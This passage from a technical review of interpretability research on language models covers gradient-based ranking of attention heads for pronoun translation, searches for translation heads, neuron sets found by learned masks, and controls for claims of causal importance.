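The pronoun and the cue each appear in both the English and the German text. In a decoder-only model, each word also has two positions that might matter: the one where the model reads the word and the one before it, where the model predicts it. The sweep covers ten relations, each pairing a position that attends with a position it attends to. EuroLLM 1.7B has 384 heads, which gives 3,840 head–relation pairs, and each pair needs its own run through all 12,000 examples.

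For the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, each run takes 26 minutes on one high-end GPU, so running all 13,440 pairs would take 5,824 GPU hours. Maka and colleagues therefore swept only five of the ten relations in this model, choosing those that had helped the smaller EuroLLM most. They swept all ten in EuroLLM 1.7B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B.

### A loss that counts only mistakes

The quick ranking needs a loss whose gradient predicts the change in accuracy. Theirs, the token-level max-margin loss, is

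L = max(0, μ − P(right word) + P(most probable wrong word))

where μ is a margin that the experimenter chooses. With μ = 0, which they used, the loss is above zero only if the model prefers a wrong word. Suppose it gives "er" a probability of 0.30, "sie" 0.50 and "es" 0.10. The loss is 0.20. If it gives "er" 0.60 and "sie" 0.25, the loss is 0 and the example adds nothing to the gradient. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the ranking therefore depends on roughly 1,800 of the 12,000 examples.

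One backward pass per example gives the slope of the loss with respect to every attention weight s in the model. The score of a head–relation pair is

G = average over examples of the largest −∂L/∂s

where "largest" matters only if the pronoun or the cue spans several tokens. The minus sign makes the score positive when more attention would reduce the loss.

This is only one of the two factors in the first-order estimate from earlier sections, which multiplies the gradient by the size of the change. Suppose two heads both have a gradient of 0.3, but one already gives the cue a weight of 0.90 and the other only 0.05. Raising both weights to 0.99 should reduce the loss by about 0.03 for the first head and 0.28 for the second, yet G ranks them equally. Multiplying by 0.99 − s would take no extra passes and might improve the ranking.

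### Average precision

To compare the ranking with the sweep, Maka and colleagues first classify a pair as important if the intervention raises accuracy above the 99% confidence interval around the unmodified model's score. For EuroLLM 1.7B on ContraPro, this threshold is 0.8 points above the unmodified score, or a net gain of about 96 examples.

Average precision then measures how near the top of the ranking the qualifying pairs are. Go down the list, stop at each qualifying pair, and compute the share of pairs so far that qualify. The average of these shares is the average precision. Here is a made-up ranking of five pairs:

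| Rank by gradient | Real change in accuracy | Qualifies? | Share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | no | |
| 3 | +0.4 | no | |
| 4 | +1.5 | yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | −1.2 | no | |

The average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking would put the two qualifying pairs first and score 1. Turning this list upside down would put them at ranks 2 and 5, for a score of (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45. In a long list, a random order scores about as much as the share of pairs that qualify, which is close to zero if few do. (Nakai and colleagues used the same formula to score single neurons.)

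Average precision hardly distinguishes a low rank from a much lower one. If the second qualifying pair were at rank 900 of a longer list, the score would be about 0.50, and moving the pair down to rank 3,000 would barely change it. Kramár and colleagues' curves, by contrast, show how many interventions a search needs to reach such a low-ranked pair. A report of average precision should therefore also give the rank of the last qualifying pair.

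### What the ranking found

This table gives the average precision for three of the seven losses that Maka and colleagues compared. "Log-likelihood" is the ordinary training loss, −log P(right word). "Contrast" is the max-margin loss without the cutoff at zero, so it includes the examples the model gets right.

| Model and test | Log-likelihood | Contrast | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, five context sentences | 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
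| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, one context sentence | 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns, half the relations | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German omitted verbs | 0.356 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The max-margin loss scored highest of the seven in five of these settings. A score of 0.54 means that roughly half of the pairs a researcher tests while looking for qualifying ones will not qualify. That is far better than chance but much too unreliable to use without verification.

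In the two settings where another loss had higher average precision, and for Qwen on French pronouns, all the qualifying pairs were still in the top 1% of the max-margin ranking. After looking at the ranks in all the sweeps, Maka and colleagues chose to test the top 3%. For the larger EuroLLM, this reduces the interventions on ContraPro from 13,440 to about 400, and the total compute from 5,824 GPU hours to 175. Computing the gradients takes only 39 minutes of that, though it needs more than twice as much GPU memory as a normal run.

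The saving of more than 96% follows directly from testing only 3% of the pairs, and a random shortlist of the same length would save even more. The figure is meaningful only because the full sweeps show where the qualifying pairs were. Maka and colleagues then applied the method to 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity, including translation into Polish and Russian. They ran no full sweeps for those two languages, so the number of heads missed there is unknown.

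The comparison also uses the same examples for the gradients and the sweep. The gradients come from examples that the model got wrong, and the sweep checks whether an intervention corrects them. With 12,000 examples this probably makes little difference, but ranking on half and sweeping on the other half would have been a cleaner test.

### Why log-likelihood failed

The change of loss improved the ranking a hundredfold in the first row of the table, with the model, the examples and the interventions all the same. Most of the gain came from comparing the right word with a wrong one. Suppose that forcing two different heads to attend to the cue has these effects:

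| | P(er) | P(sie) | log P(er) | P(er) − P(sie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| Head A forced | 0.36 | 0.60 | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Head B forced | 0.36 | 0.44 | −1.02 | −0.08 |

Head A makes every pronoun more likely, perhaps because it helps the model recognize that a pronoun comes next. Head B shifts probability from the wrong pronoun to the right one. Both heads get the same log-likelihood score, although A makes the mistake slightly worse and B nearly corrects it. If a model has many heads like A, they will fill the top of a log-likelihood ranking.

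The omitted verbs are an exception, since log-likelihood scored 0.36 on them. Their alternatives are eight other verbs from the rest of the test set. A head that raises the probability of the right verb is unlikely to raise an unrelated verb's probability equally, so log-likelihood and the contrast should mostly agree. With pronouns, the wrong answers become likely for the same reasons as the right one.

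Ignoring the examples that the model gets right brought a smaller gain, from 0.42 to 0.54 in the first row. Making the model more confident of an answer that is already right doesn't raise accuracy. Using probabilities instead of their logarithms also helped a little (0.54 against 0.48). The slope of log P is 1/P, so an example where the right word has probability 0.01 can count 40 times as much as one where it has probability 0.40, even though the second is much closer to being corrected.

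None of this makes the max-margin loss the best choice for every task. Maka and colleagues also tried the names task described earlier, in which the model has to name the person who received something. EuroLLM 1.7B gets 99.9% of these right, so a loss that counts only mistakes would have had about ten examples to work with out of 10,000. They used the difference in log probabilities instead and measured the effect of each intervention by the logit margin. Average precision was 0.65. All 37 pairs that raised the margin by more than 0.60 were in the top 3% of the ranking. (The paper counts 53,760 interventions in this sweep, but 384 heads and 14 relations give 5,376.)

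### Where the gradients went wrong

Across all the pairs in a sweep, the gradient score predicts the size of the effect poorly. Its correlation with the change in accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.42, depending on the setting. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.88 among the pairs that raised accuracy, but a researcher can identify those pairs only after running the sweep.

Maka and colleagues give a reason why the harmful interventions are hard to predict. Forcing a head to attend to the cue takes attention away from the tokens it attended to before, and the gradient for the cue's weight doesn't account for this loss. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.10 to the cue and 0.90 to another token. Suppose also that the margin between the right and the wrong pronoun rises by 0.2 per unit of attention to the cue and by 0.5 per unit of attention to the other token. The score is 0.2, so the intervention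 looks helpful. But it moves 0.89 of the attention from the other token to the cue, which changes the margin by 0.89 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.27.

Verification would remove this head from the shortlist, but the same omission causes false negatives. If attention to the other token lowers the margin by 0.5 per unit, a head with a cue gradient of only 0.05 would improve the margin by 0.89 × (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.49. Subtracting the other tokens' weighted gradients would correct both errors to first order, and the same backward pass already computes those gradients.

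Another limitation is that the max-margin loss with μ = 0 contains no information about the examples the model gets right, so it can't be used to predict how many of them an intervention will make wrong. A positive μ would include the examples that the model gets right by only a small margin.

The gradients for individual examples are unreliable too. Maka and colleagues computed the gradient for three heads at eleven settings of C between 0.01 and 0.99. On single examples it rose and fell and even changed sign, so the slope at one setting could have the wrong sign for a large change. The average over the whole test set changed steadily in one direction, so a ranking from one prompt would have been much less trustworthy than one from thousands.

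### What the heads do

Some of the heads help with several kinds of ambiguity. In EuroLLM 1.7B, forcing heads 6 and 14 of layer 18 to attend to different cues, in different languages, improved accuracy for both pronouns and verbs. Maka and colleagues suggest that such heads write similar information to the model whatever they attend to.

Attention alone was a poor way to find useful heads. In EuroLLM 1.7B on German pronouns, the correlation between a head's average attention to the cue and its effect on accuracy was only 0.05. Head 9 of layer 14 attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, but raising that attention to 0.99 didn't improve accuracy. Lowering it to 0.01 didn't significantly reduce accuracy either, so the lack of improvement probably wasn't because the head was already doing its job as well as possible. Other heads attend to the same tokens and may be able to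 take over, which makes this head similar to a neuron that tracks a property the output doesn't depend on.

Maka and colleagues also trained four head–relation pairs to give more attention to the cue, which tests whether the gains remain when attention isn't artificially forced. For one pair, forced attention had raised pronoun accuracy by 2.8 points, and training raised it by 2.7. For another, forced attention had raised it by 3.6 points, but training raised it by only 1.0. BLEU stayed between 20.9 and 21.4, compared with 21.4 for the original model.

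### Other searches for translation heads

Three other studies looked for heads involved in translation as a whole, and their results depend just as heavily on what the experimenter compares. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA2-7B translate single words, using prompts that ended in the name of the target language and contrasting prompts that replaced that name with "Nothing". They used path patching, which changes one head while holding other components at their original activations, and counted a head as crucial if the logit of the right word changed by more than 1%. Fewer than 5% of heads qualified, and language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60% of these heads. Replacing the crucial heads' outputs with averages greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to random heads changed it by no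 more than 2%.

Removing the name of the target language removes information about which language to write, but not about what to say. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied these two kinds of information separately. Their prompts contain five example translations and no instructions. One contrasting prompt uses correct translations in a mixture of languages, and the other uses sentences in the right language that are unrelated to the source sentences. They patched each head's average activation from intact prompts into the run on the contrasting prompt and measured how far this restored the probability of the right word.

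Only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The language heads and the meaning heads were mostly different, with an intersection over union of 0.13 between the top 5% of each list. When Gemma 3 12B translated from English, zeroing the top 1% of language heads left it unable to keep to the target language. When it translated into English, it stayed in English whichever heads were zeroed, but zeroing the meaning heads badly damaged the translations. Zeroing random heads did less harm in both cases.

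Lasnier and colleagues looked up the heads from the word-translation study in their own results for LLaMA2-7B. Four of the top five were language heads, as expected from a comparison that removes the name of the language. The head that Zhang and colleagues had found most important had almost no effect. Three of the top five heads that Wang and colleagues had edited to reduce wrong-language output were meaning heads, which may help explain why that edit lowered BLEU so much.

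*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three studies to use gradients. It applied attribution patching to every head for 56 translation directions among eight languages, with 100 examples for each direction. Its metric is how much more probable a correct translation becomes when the prompt contains its source sentence instead of an unrelated one. Because the target sentence stays the same, a head that only makes fluent German more likely has little effect on the metric.

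They also computed the scores on three kinds of control prompt. In the most useful kind, neither source sentence matches the translation, so a head scores highly only if it responds to changes of source in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score across all heads was 3.0 times as high on real translations as on these controls, and the average for the top ten heads was 5.2 times as high. Mean-ablating the ten heads that most favored the correct translation lowered BLEU about twice as much as ablating ten random heads from the same layers. It also made the model worse at multiple-choice questions, so these heads also contribute to tasks other than translation.

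Lasnier and colleagues exactly patched every head in models with billions of parameters, although Brinton and colleagues call exact patching of every head intractable. Running attribution patching on Lasnier and colleagues' prompts and comparing the scores with the exact results would also test how well the gradient estimates what a head contributes now, rather than what it could contribute.

### From heads to neurons

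The lesson about the loss should carry over completely to neurons, because the same backward pass gives the gradients with respect to neuron activations and attention weights. A neuron search for pronouns should therefore use the difference in score between the right pronoun and its closest rival. Which examples to leave out depends on the intervention. A search for neurons whose ablation does harm should concentrate on examples the model gets right, because only those answers can become wrong. The answers that were right by a narrow margin will change first.

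Averaging over many examples and scoring control prompts should also help with neurons, and neither takes more compute as the number of neurons grows. For the example above, a control could use two preceding sentences with different nouns of the same gender. Neurons that score highly on this control are responding to the noun rather than its gender.

The intervention doesn't carry over to neurons, because a neuron doesn't attend to a cue and has no natural equivalent of an attention weight of 0.99. The nearest substitute is to change the noun in the first sentence, for example from a key to a lamp ("die Lampe", feminine), and patch in a neuron's activation from that version. This shows whether the neuron carries the noun's gender. The patch is a smaller change than raising a weight from near zero to 0.99, so the linear approximation may be more accurate for neurons than it was for heads.

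The size of the shortlist is a bigger problem. Three percent of the 3,840 pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B is about 115 interventions, while 3% of the 352,256 neurons in LLaMA2-7B is 10,568. Testing that many neurons at 26 minutes each would take about 4,600 GPU hours, most of what the full sweep of heads would have taken in the larger EuroLLM. To stay within 400 interventions, a neuron search could test only the top 0.11%, and the results for heads don't show that the important neurons would rank that high.

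Single neurons also tend to have smaller effects than heads. If none changes accuracy by 0.8 points, no neuron qualifies and average precision is undefined. The probability margin would detect smaller effects, and it should need fewer examples because it can change even when the answer doesn't. With 500 examples instead of 12,000, an intervention on a model the size of EuroLLM 9B would take about a minute. Sweeping one layer of 11,008 neurons would then take about 200 GPU hours, slightly more than the 175 needed for the shortlist of heads.

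## Sets of neurons: how few are enough, and whether others would do

Ranking neurons and testing them one at a time can miss a group that matters only as a group. It also doesn't show how many of the shortlisted neurons a behavior needs, or whether a different set would work just as well. Finding out requires intervening on several neurons at once, and even a small model has too many combinations to try. The experiments in this section use different methods to avoid testing every combination. All of them use language models, and none tested translation.

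### When either of two neurons is enough

Two neurons, x and y, can substitute for each other, as in the integrated-gradients example, if both have activation 1 and the metric is

m = min(x + y, 1)

Zeroing either one changes nothing, and its gradient is 0 as well, because m is flat around x = y = 1.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues built a tiny Transformer that computes this kind of function, with two attention heads in place of the neurons. None of the three search methods they tried found both heads. They add that a later gradient method, though very effective in general, did no better on this task.

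In the opposite case the model needs both neurons, as with m = max(0, x + y − 1). The two metrics compare as follows:

| Active neurons | m if either is enough | m if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 |
| x only | 1 | 0 |
| y only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

A simple measure of how far the effects are from adding up is

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing x alone − effect of changing y alone

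This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if either neuron is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if both are needed. It is 0 if the effects are additive.

The bottom row of the table suggests a way to find redundant neurons. In a run where neither neuron is active, restoring x or y alone raises m from 0 to 1 in the "either" column but has no effect in the "both" column. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves in general that writing altered activations into a clean run finds all the components that are needed together but not all the redundant ones, and that writing clean activations into an altered run does the reverse. Most neuron studies intervene on the clean run, so they are prone to missing redundant neurons. The proof also implies that the smallest set able to preserve a behavior isn't unique, because it needs only one component from each redundant group, and that component can be any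 member of the group.

Sometimes a redundant component becomes active only after the main one is ablated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes this in the names task, where ablating a head that copies the right name causes a backup head to take over. The backup usually compensates only in part, so ablating the first head still has a measurable effect, but the head looks less important than it is. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that such backups may be easier to find, because a researcher can ablate the components already discovered and see whether new ones start to matter. With x and y, the researcher has no discovered component to start from, so the search may have to cover sets.

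*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether four models have a backup for the circuit (a set of connections between components) that produces a behavior. The experimenters found the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the behavior, removed it, and ran the same search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing, so a compact backup is unlikely, though a larger or more diffuse one could exist.

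Theoretical work also gives a reason to expect redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that, for certain kinds of training data, gradient descent tends to find solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so if any one is lost, the others can compensate.

### Learning the set by gradient descent

The LSTM language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 1,300 neurons, few enough to zero one at a time, but these form about 118 billion possible groups of four. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022) used gradient descent to search for sets of neurons in the same model.

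They gave every neuron a mask value z between 0 and 1 and a replacement activation b. The intervention changes the neuron's activation h to

new h = (1 − z) × h + z × b

so z = 0 leaves the neuron alone and z = 1 replaces its activation with b. Training adjusts z and b for all the neurons together to lower

ratio = P(word the model prefers) / P(alternative word)

In "The kid behind the tree avoids", the alternative to "avoids" is "avoid". If the model gives "avoids" a probability of 0.04 and "avoid" a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 4. The intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1.

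With no limit on the number of neurons, training could change all of them. De Cao and colleagues therefore limit how many mask values can differ from zero. A count of this kind has no useful gradient, since moving z from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change it. Their solution is to draw each z at random during training and limit the expected count, which does change smoothly. The draw works like this:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

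z = min(1, max(0, s × (r − l) + l))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and σ is an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a separate γ for each neuron, and τ controls how strongly the draws cluster near 0 and 1. The constant l is just below 0 and the constant r is just above 1, so that z can be exactly 0. For example, with l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, s = 0.05 gives 0.05 × 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.04, which the formula turns into 0. Lowering γ makes z more likely to be 0.

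Training then minimizes

ratio + λ × (expected number of nonzero mask values − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the number of neurons used is above the limit, which increases the penalty for using too many. After training, De Cao and colleagues set each mask value to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

They tried this on verb number and on pronouns in sentences such as "The ranger yelled because he". For each task they trained one intervention in each direction, such as singular to plural and plural to singular. Some interventions changed the neurons only at the subject, and others changed them at every word. Averaged over several runs, the results on sentences not used in training were:

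| Task | Where the neurons change | Neurons in the set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | subject only | 5.7 | 91.5% |
| Verb number | every word | 2.0 | 95.8% |
| Pronoun | subject only | 5.3 | 93.9% |
| Pronoun | every word | 3.0 | 99.9% |

Changing about 0.4% of the neurons at a single word is therefore enough to reverse most of the model's choices. Five newly trained models of the same design averaged 4.7 neurons and 88.7% success on verb number.

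The selected sets are fairly stable across runs but not identical. In ten runs on verb number that intervened only at the subject, the method selected neurons 79, 93, 498 and 630 every time, neuron 571 in eight runs, and four others less often. Neurons 776 and 988, which stood out when Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each neuron in turn, were selected in only two runs and one run, respectively. But when the intervention covered every word, all ten runs selected neuron 776, along with neuron 79, which Lakretz and colleagues hadn't singled out. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the neurons selected at the subject start a memory of its number, which other neurons then store. Both sets control the verb, and which one the search finds depends on where it can intervene.

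The replacement values are extreme. For neuron 79 at the subject, they average −0.96 to make the verb singular and 0.99 to make it plural, and an LSTM neuron's value can only range from −1 to 1. Like the large shifts in M-BERT, these replacements show that the neurons can control the verb, but not how much they normally contribute.

De Cao and colleagues also compared their method with integrated gradients. Zeroing the 26 neurons ranked highest by integrated gradients reversed only 31.5% of the model's choices. But their own method used learned replacement values instead of zero, so the gap may have little to do with which neurons each method selected. Learning replacement values for the integrated-gradients neurons would settle this, and learning them for six random neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters. The paper includes neither test. The comparison with REINFORCE,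 which learns a mask by random trial and error, is fairer. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach a reversal rate of 87.6% with six neurons, while the smooth mask took half an hour.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that the neurons have no other discernible role, because changing them at the subject barely altered the model's other predictions. These side effects were equally small whether or not the masks were trained with a penalty for them. However, the sentences are short and built from templates, so the experiment would not have revealed whether a neuron also tracks quotation marks, for example.

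### How few are enough to do the task

The sets of neurons that De Cao and colleagues found can reverse an answer while the rest of the model works normally. It takes many more neurons to produce the right answer when every other neuron is fixed at its average. Arora, Wu and colleagues measured this number for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

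They scored the neurons with Jafari and colleagues' gradient rules, plus a correction for gated layers, where a neuron's activation is the product of two terms. Suppose the terms are 2 and 3, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each term by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the neuron's inputs get a total score of 12, twice its activation. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Without this correction, a path's score would double at each gated layer it passes through.

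The scores came from 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject. Arora and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring neurons together on 40 other pairs, using two measures:

- *Faithfulness* is the fraction f from the MIB benchmark, computed with every neuron outside the set at its average. It should be 1.
- *Completeness* is the same fraction with the neurons inside the set at their averages and the rest of the model intact. It should be 0.

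Completeness matters because neurons can be redundant. In the example where either x or y is enough, the set containing only x has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because y is still enough after x is removed. The set containing both has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as it should. Completeness can therefore reveal that a set leaves out redundant neurons, even if nobody knows which ones.

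About 200 neurons brought both measures close to their ideal values, which means few neurons outside the set could have been serving the same function. This count treats a neuron at two word positions as two neurons. Ranking neurons by integrated gradients took ten backward passes instead of one and needed more neurons for the same result. The count also depends on how a neuron is defined. When Arora and colleagues used the components of each feed-forward layer's output vector instead of the activations inside the layer, they needed about 100 times as many neurons.

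For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track the noun's number. Those at "cars", just before the verb, are mostly in the last layers and help select the verb form. One middle-layer neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English and Russian.

A large circuit can still contain a neuron that changes the answer by itself. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above their cutoff. They chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions were easy to interpret and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a fixed factor changed the model's top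 answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

They then multiplied the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. In most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron evidently matters for the step from a state to its capital, but the model also needs other neurons to identify which state the question is about.

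Not every behavior has a neuron like this. When Arora and colleagues asked the same model for the opposites of words in nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons associated with particular languages but none that controlled the output language by itself.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A learned mask returns one set of neurons that works, and a ranking returns its top few hundred neurons, but neither shows how many other sets would have worked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint on small language models, answers this for groups small enough to test completely.

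A demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the study. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. This shows that the group matters, but perhaps removing only four of those neurons, or four different ones, would have had the same effect.

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must work out that the main character is Simba before it can answer "Scar". The metric is the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate one. For each question, the procedure was:

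1. Run the model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and record its activations at the last token.
2. Rank the neurons by the first-order estimate of how much patching in these activations would lower the metric.
3. Patch each of the top 300 for real.
4. Keep the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
5. Patch every subset of these 12 neurons, which makes 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, interventions.

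Verification and subset testing together take about 4,400 forward passes per question. Each added neuron doubles the number of subsets, so a group of 20 would need more than a million passes.

Yavuz used three models and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly by a clear enough margin. "Flipped" means that the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, and "disjoint" subsets are subsets that share no neuron:

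| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Median size of that subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped answers with disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

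With all 12 neurons patched, the models generated text that began with the intermediate answer for 9, 9 and 8 of the questions. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Disjoint subsets can arise when neurons' effects simply add up, so the last row of the table is not necessarily evidence of redundancy, where one set of neurons stands in for another. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the metric by 1 regardless of the others, so that none is a backup for any other. If the metric starts at 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain three disjoint groups of four. If it starts at 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four. Whether disjoint subsets exist in this example depends only on how confident the model was initially.

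Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Of the 28 flipped answers, 15 started with the metric below 4, and 13 of those had disjoint subsets. Only 4 of the 13 that started higher did. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact split may not replicate.

Additive effects can't fully explain this, though. If effects were perfectly additive, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if their combined effect was more than twice the starting metric. In Llama, the median effect of all 12 neurons was 1.89 times the starting metric, so at most five of the 11 questions could have met this condition. Yet seven had disjoint subsets. Either some neurons in the group counteracted the others, or the helpful ones had overlapping effects. Yavuz found signs of overlap in all three models, since a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate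 effects.

Little of this overlap is visible in pairs of neurons. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold. But in some models the calculations were imprecise enough to miss interactions of well over half a logit, and many small overlaps can add up to a large one.

The evidence for the disjoint subsets is also limited, because Yavuz checked them only by the metric. In the Lion King example in Qwen, the four subsets he checked by generating text all shared the same two neurons. Both scores used to choose the 12 neurons measure neurons individually, so neurons like x and y, with no individual effect and no gradient, would never have been chosen. The search could therefore underestimate how many alternatives the full model contains.

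### Neurons that matter but hardly vary

Yavuz's other experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass a random control without carrying the information it seems to carry. Yavuz gave the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 ten multiple-choice questions about capitals, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The metric was the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. Yavuz zeroed each neuron in two layers one at a time, chose 12 as before, and tested every subset of those 12.

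Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the metric by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the metric by 24% on ten new questions. These results would usually be enough to call them capital-city neurons.

However, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Each neuron's activation is nearly the same whatever the question. The activations have a typical size of 2.53, but on a given question they typically differ from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing therefore changes a typical neuron's activation about 21 times as much as using its value from another question. If the effect is proportional to the change, the 27% drop should shrink to about 1.3%, which is close to what Yavuz found.

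So the answer depends on these neurons. They may support something that all the questions have in common, such as answering with a letter, but they don't supply the fact that the capital of France is Paris. One neuron had the largest effect for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options.

Arora and colleagues found similar neurons and removed 12 of them from their circuits by hand because they were always active and appeared in every dataset and at many word positions. The capital circuits came from scores that compare each activation with zero, which favors such neurons. A score based on the difference between two inputs would automatically rank them lower, because a − a′ is close to zero for them.

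In the two-step questions, by contrast, the content of the activations mattered. Patching in activations from the matching simpler question lowered the metric by 1.5 to 1.9 times its starting value, depending on the model, while activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered it by 0.85 to 0.92 times that value. So roughly half of the effect may come from disturbing the neurons, and Yavuz doesn't claim that they encode only the intermediate answer.

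### Controls for a claim of causal importance

Comparing the effect of zeroing selected neurons with that of zeroing random ones shows whether the choice of neurons matters. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, used this control on small models trained on English and one other language. They selected the neurons that were most reliably more active on grammatical English sentences than on ungrammatical ones. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. But when they selected components of each layer's output vector in the same way, zeroing them did about as much damage as zeroing random components, so without the control both results would have looked like evidence for grammar neurons.

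One random group isn't enough for a close comparison. If a selected group were no better than random, it would still do more damage than each of five random groups one time in six, and more than each of 19 one time in 20. Issam and colleagues drew five random groups. Yavuz drew one per question, which matters less in the two-step experiment because none of the random groups flipped any of the 32 answers. The random neurons should also change by about as much as the selected ones. Zeroing a neuron that is already near zero tests very little, so Yavuz's capital experiment included a second control group of neurons with high activations but low estimated effects.

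Patching in activations from other inputs tests what the neurons contribute. Suppose a researcher has found 12 neurons that seem to set the tense when a model translates "The boy sees the dog" into German. Patching in their activations from "The girl saw the cat" should make the model favor a past-tense verb. Activations from "The girl sees the cat" should leave the tense alone, because that sentence is also in the present. If both patches lower the score of the present-tense verb equally, the neurons aren't specific to tense, even if they have a much larger effect than random ones. If neither patch has any effect but zeroing the neurons does, they are probably like Yavuz's capital neurons, whose activations are necessary for the output but nearly constant across inputs.

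The last control is to test the neurons on sentences that weren't used to choose them. The top 12 of thousands of neurons will include some that rank highly because of quirks in the sentences used for the ranking, and only a test on new sentences can show how many. It also matters how different the new sentences are. De Cao and colleagues tested their verb neurons on 1,000 new sentences, but built these from the same short lists of words as the training sentences, including just 20 nouns and 15 verbs. Success on this test shows that the neurons work for new combinations of familiar words, but they may not work for new words or more complex sentences.

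A narrow effect can also be the right result. Yavuz's two-step groups had nearly the same effects when he reworded the question but did little on other questions, as one would expect of neurons that help to recall particular facts. By contrast, neurons that set tense in translation should work for verbs and sentence patterns that the researcher did not use to find them.
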